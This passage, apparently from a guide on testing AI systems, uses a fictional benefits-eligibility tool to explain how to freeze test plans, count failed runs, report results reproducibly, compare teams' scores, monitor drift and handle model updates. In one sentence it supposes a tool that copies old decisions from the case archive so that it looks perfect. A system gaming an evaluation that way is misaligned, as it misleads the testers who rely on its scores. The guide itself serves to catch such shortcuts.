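A test session without failures does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the upper 95% bound after T hours without a failure is about 3/T per hour. After 24 hours, that is one failure every eight hours. In an office where ten caseworkers each use the tool for eight hours a day, this rate would mean an average of ten failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the testers work like ordinary caseworkers. If they were hunting for failures, their hourly failure rate would be a poor estimate of the rate in normal use.

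Cases from exploratory findings need their own list. The testers chose them because the tool had failed on them, so including them with the 100 randomly drawn files would overstate the tool's failure rate, or understate it once the developers have fixed those failures. The company can run this list after every update to check whether old faults have returned, and draw new random files when it needs to measure a failure rate.

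## Running, reporting and repeating the test, including after the system changes

The benefits company now has its claims, test files, acceptance ranges and misuse tests. The testers still have to run everything in an order that prevents anyone from changing the rules to fit the results.

### From pilot to verdict

1. Run a pilot on separate cases. The testers put about 30 applications through the tool that will never count towards the result. They are looking for faults in the test itself, such as comparison code that rejects "Eligible" because of the capital letter. NAAIMES recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until the setup works.

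2. Freeze the plan. The testers give the plan, the code and the answer key version numbers, and send the audit office a hash of each file. NAAIMES suggests a numbering scheme that separates changes of design (version 2.0.0) from additions (1.1.0) and bug fixes (1.0.1), so that anyone can trace a result to the exact test behind it.

3. Run every file. The testers save each input, output and error message, and tag each run as debugging, tuning or final, so that nobody later mistakes a pilot result for a final one.

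4. Read the transcripts, the full records of individual runs, and look for faults.

5. Log every deviation from the plan, with the date, the reason, the files affected and whether the testers had already seen the score.

6. Apply the pass rule once.

Testers should read the transcripts of wrong answers and a random sample of the right ones, because a tool that copied the old decision from the case archive would look perfect. If 5% of the right answers came from such a shortcut, reading 59 of their transcripts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Researchers at Princeton University used a language model to check the transcripts of customer-service agents. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores did not show.

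If the testers find from the transcripts that the test program cut off some long letters, they should correct the program and rerun all 400 files, not just the 28 the tool got wrong. When they repeated the test with nothing changed, five of the 28 wrong answers became right and eight right answers became wrong. Rerunning only the 28 would have counted the five gains but missed the eight losses, giving a score of 377 instead of 369.

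### Runs that produce no answer

Suppose the refusal test has 969 eligible applicants and allows 12 errors. The tool wrongly refuses 10 applicants, times out on 9 files and crashes on 3, and a content filter blocks 2 more. Whether the tool passes depends on the plan's rule for those 14 files.

| Rule for the 14 files | Errors | Error rate | Errors allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10 of 955 | 1.0% | 11 | Pass |
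| Count them as errors | 24 of 969 | 2.5% | 12 | Fail |
| Report them separately | 10 of 969, plus 14 unlabelled | 1.0% and 1.4% | 12, plus a separate limit on unlabelled files | Depends on that limit |

The company could object to counting unlabelled files as errors, because when the system times out it refuses nobody, and a caseworker decides the file in the usual way. That is a fair argument for reporting these files separately, if the plan limits how many there can be, but not for leaving them out. The company has to make this argument before the test, because afterwards everyone knows which rule gives a pass.

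The test plan can allow one rerun if the testers' own network fails, because the tool didn't cause that failure. Someone who can't see the right answers should decide which failures qualify, using only the error messages.

Members of the international network faced the same choice in a July 2025 exercise on AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain that graders marked a response "NA" when, for example, a technical failure made it impossible to judge. The pass rate was the number of passes divided by all tasks, so an NA lowered it as much as a failure did. But the network excluded NAs when it measured how often grading models disagreed with people. If an agent passed 40 of 100 tasks, failed 50 and had 10 NAs, its pass rate would be 40% under the network's rule and 44% if NAs were excluded.

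Faults in the test environment are harder to deal with. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the cybersecurity tests, agents met bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. It suggests considering whether to exclude tasks on which agents repeatedly meet such bugs and fail. If an agent solved 40 of 100 tasks, excluding 13% of the failures would raise its score from 40% to 43%, and excluding 40% of them would raise it to 53%.

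Testers risk looking for bugs only where the agent failed. UK AISI notes that the affected tasks were still solvable by other means, so some of those failures may reflect the agent's ability as well as the bug. It would be fairer to check the environment for every task, exclude defective tasks whether or not the agent succeeded, and publish the score with and without those tasks.

### What the report must contain

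A second team can repeat the test only if the report is specific enough.

| Part of the report | Too vague to repeat | Enough to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Assesses the tool's quality" | The exact claim, the population and the period |
| System | "The current version" | The full conditions list, with version numbers, prompt, host and dates of the runs |
| Cases | "Representative applications" | The register, the sampling code and seed, the weights and the hash of the files |
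| Right answers | "Checked by experts" | The panel's instructions, its rate of agreement and every later correction |
| Grading | "Scored automatically" | The code version or, for a grading model, its version, prompt and results against human graders |
| Failed runs | No mention | The number of each kind and the rule for counting them |
| Results | "93% accurate" | The counts, the confidence bounds with their formula, and the result of each run on each case |
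| Procedure | "Followed good practice" | The frozen plan, the deviations and all earlier attempts |
| Interests | No mention | Who paid for the test, who ran it and what they gain from a pass |

Most of these items appear in existing guidance. According to Princeton University, the reporting practices in NIST's draft AI 800-2 include quantifying uncertainty, considering results for individual items as well as averages, and qualifying claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to make transcripts a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe. They also want reports to include the variation between runs of each task.

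NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep the full logs of both the tested model and any grading model. It also asks them to record the model version, host, settings and exact code version, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without these details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), adds conflicts of interest to the minimum information evaluators should share.

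None of this guidance is mainly about pass-or-fail tests, so the company has to add the acceptance range and the number of attempts itself.

Some of the report can't be public. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers. For the benefits tool, the audit office should get everything, but the company's developers should not see the final test files.

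Published evaluations usually contain much less than this. Leaderboards, research papers, company blogs and model cards (short documents that describe a model) use incompatible formats and often omit details that readers need to interpret a score. A 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, found that only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without either, readers can't tell whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

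### When two teams agree

Suppose the company tests the tool on about 400 applications and gets 91.0% right, while the audit office tests it on 400 others and gets 88.5%. Each result has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Because the samples are separate, the variances add up:

standard error of the difference = √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points.

If only chance separated the two results, they would differ by less than 1.96 × 2.1 ≈ 4.2 points 95% of the time. The actual difference is 2.5 points, so the results are compatible. Even so, under a crude pass rule of "at least 90% correct", the tool would pass the company's test and fail the audit office's.

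Although the results are compatible, the two teams' long-run scores could still differ, since the 95% interval for the true difference runs from −1.7 to +6.7 points. If the plan requires agreement within 3 points, these samples are too small to show it. The usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% interval to lie within that margin, and even two identical scores would give an interval of ±3.5 points.

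Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but it can miss real differences. ISED gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think that one is better. That conclusion is right for 100 questions. With 830 and 870 correct answers on separate sets of 1,000 questions, however, the intervals are 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%. They still overlap slightly, but the 4-point difference is 2.5 times its standard error, which is more than chance would normally produce.

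Now suppose that both teams had used the same 400 files, and that the company got 364 right and the audit office 354. Those are still 91.0% and 88.5%. But on shared files, most of the sampling error cancels out:

variance of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂,

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the results. The company's repeat test, in which chance allowed a difference of about 1.8 points between runs, implies a ρ of about 0.82. A difference of 2.5 points is therefore too much. The same two scores are compatible on separate samples and incompatible on shared files. With shared files, the auditors can also go straight to the applications whose labels differ and look for the cause.

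If the company's answer key is wrong or its sample contains too few photographs, the audit office will get the same misleading score by rerunning the same files. The office should therefore rerun those files to check the procedure and also test a fresh sample to check the company's accuracy claim.

### Three institutes test the same model

Government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tried such a comparison in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, on public benchmarks and met weekly to compare their work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for two of the benchmarks:

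| Benchmark | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading, with some unanswerable questions), F-score | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.5 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their first results differed by more than 5 points. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the difference arose because their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and because they had set different token limits. After the corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points.

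The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 of the 1,319 questions. Chance could explain a gap that large only if the two teams' results differed on roughly 115 of the shared questions. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, server load changed only 16 final answers on a set of the same size with a smaller Llama model. The British and American methods therefore probably still differed. The gap may be due to the worked examples, since the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight and the British team apparently used others.

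The SQuAD2.0 results differed because the teams chose different prompts on purpose. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The resulting gap of 9.4 points is far larger than the standard errors, which cover only the variation that the testers sampled and not their choice of prompt. All three scores can be correct for the same model under different conditions, but a report that gave only "SQuAD2.0: 82.7 ± 0.3" would suggest far more certainty than the exercise supports.

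Later exercises moved on to languages and agents. In Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, language experts found errors in the automated results. For the cybersecurity tests of July 2025, the teams agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied some of the settings. One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the token limit led to almost no additional tasks being solved.

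In the part of that exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, by contrast, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other countries mostly translated tasks and checked the grading in their own languages. This shows whether people and grading models agree about the same transcripts, but not whether another team would have obtained those transcripts. The two grading models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases.

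The company and the audit office should use the cybersecurity teams' method to test the benefits tool. They should first run the same small set of files under the same conditions and resolve every unexplained difference. If the audit office changes the scanner or the host only after that, it will know what caused any change in the score.

### Models that nobody can retest

Llama-3.1 405B is an open model, so anyone who has saved its weights can repeat the 2024 exercise. Once the host of a closed model withdraws a version, its customers and other outsiders can't run that version again, however good the report is. The network's July 2025 results are also hard to repeat because it published them under labels such as "Model A", and outsiders don't know which models to test.

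A later team can regrade stored outputs if the answer key was wrong or the grading program misread an answer, but it can't recover text the model never wrote. In the 2024 exercise, stored outputs would have been enough to correct the extraction of answers. A token limit that cut off the model's reasoning would have required a new run.

The benefits company should therefore save the outputs for every test file and negotiate a period in which its supplier offers both the old and new versions, so that the audit office can finish its repeat test before the old version is withdrawn. If a family appeals in 2030 against a refusal from 2028, the city may no longer be able to run the tool that labelled the application, but it can use the saved records to show what the tool produced, under which conditions, and how often that version was wrong.

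### When a pass expires

A passing test result applies to the system, inputs and use that the testers examined. A change to any of these can make the result out of date.

| What changed | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces the old version | Compare both versions on the same files, then run an acceptance test |
| The host's setup | Three of the twenty check files get a different label | Ask the host what changed, and rerun the full test if it can't explain |
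| The inputs | More applicants send photographs | Recalculate the error rate with the new shares |
| The right answers | The city raises the income limit | Decide the test files again under the new rule and rerun them |
| The people | Caseworkers overrule fewer labels than before | Repeat the test of labels accepted unread |
| The use | The office wants to process disability claims | Write a new claim and test it on new files |

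A changed mix of inputs can end a pass even if nobody has touched the tool. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly refused 1.5% of eligible applicants who sent scans and 5% of those who sent photographs. If m is the share who send photographs, the overall rate reaches the 2% limit when

1.5% + 3.5% × m = 2%, so m ≈ 14%.

The company can print that figure in the manual, and the office can check it against its own register.

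Other changes happen without warning, so the office needs to keep sampling. Suppose that each month, without seeing the labels, caseworkers decide enough recent applications to include 100 eligible applicants. The office investigates if the tool wrongly refused four or more of them. If the tool's true rate of wrongful refusals jumps from 1% to 4%, this rule gives a 57% chance of an alarm each month and a 92% chance within three months. If the rate stays at 1%, the office still has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A bigger monthly sample would improve both detection and the false alarm rate but take more of the caseworkers' time.

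Guidance on this kind of monitoring is still limited. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature for NIST AI 800-4, its report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A fixed expiry date for a test result, such as one year, is easy to enforce and catches changes that nobody noticed. But it should only be a backstop, since the supplier might replace the model the day after the test.

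### An update that breaks 30 cases and repairs 15

When the supplier releases a new version, the company runs it on 1,000 stored applications for which it already has the old version's results.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 900 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 55 |

Accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.5%. The 955 files on which both versions were right or both were wrong don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 45. If the update made no real difference, either version would be equally likely to be the correct one on each of those 45 files. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would then occur only 3.6% of the time.

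To estimate the size of the loss, let b be the number of broken cases, c the number of repaired ones and n the total:

standard error of the change = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 0.225) / 1,000 ≈ 0.67 points.

The change is −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to −0.2. If the company had tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000 files, the standard error would have been 1.2 points. The interval would then have run from −3.8 to +0.8, which includes zero, so the company could not have distinguished the same loss from chance.

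Some of the 45 changes probably have nothing to do with the update. When the testers ran the tool again without changing it, it gave 3.25% of files a different label, or about 32 in 1,000. To find the files the update broke, the testers can run both versions several more times on the 45 and look for consistent differences. They should leave the original score as it is, since these files are no longer a fair sample.

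The company also has to check which errors the update caused. About 850 of the 1,000 applicants are eligible. If all 30 broken files belonged to eligible applicants and all 15 repaired files to ineligible ones, the rate of wrongful refusals would rise by 3.5 percentage points. That increase alone would exceed the 2% limit, although overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

When a system is updated, the company should again have to show that any loss in accuracy is acceptable. Suppose the plan allows a loss of at most 1 point. This update fails because the interval extends to −2.8. An update that broke 20 cases and repaired 15 would also fail. Its measured loss of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance, but the interval would extend to −1.7, so the company would not have shown that the true loss was within the limit. Testing more files, or running each file several times, would narrow the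 interval.

The company should compare each update with the version that passed the acceptance test, not with the one just before it. If each update were allowed to score 1 point lower than its predecessor, four updates a year could lower the score by 4 points without any of them breaking the rule.

### Changes agreed in advance

A full acceptance test takes about 1,140 files and 34,000 euros of caseworkers' time, so the company will not want to negotiate a new one for every update. In December 2022, the US Congress addressed a similar problem with medical devices by allowing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without submitting each one for a new review.

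The FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for carrying them out, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against stated criteria and release the update. For example, a manufacturer of software that finds nodules on lung scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, provided it still finds a stated share of nodules in a separate test set. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a retrained version that misses that target, or to make the software diagnose a different disease.

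Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A draft European standard on quality management, prEN 18286, repeats this definition with small changes and also has a clause on changes to AI systems.

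Article 43 adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The benefits tool changes when its supplier replaces the whole model from time to time, not by learning from the applications it reads. The general definition of a substantial modification still appears to let the company plan for such replacements. It is unclear how precise the plan must be, but "we may improve the model" could hardly count, because an assessor could not evaluate a change that vague.

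The larger difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, while for public benefits and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The benefits company could therefore write and approve its own change plan. The city can correct this by making the plan part of the contract and giving the audit office a veto.

Such a plan might allow the company to adopt a newer version of the same supplier's model up to twice a year, with a prompt adjusted only on the tuning files. Each new version would first be tested on the 1,000 stored files, where it could lose at most 1 point. This check takes little work because caseworkers have already decided those files, and it would stop the worst updates early. A version that passed would then go through the full acceptance test on fresh applications and the misuse test with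 self-employed applicants. The old version would stay in service until the new one had passed both tests, and the office could switch back if its monthly sample triggered an alarm. The plan would not cover adding disability claims, however well the new version performed.
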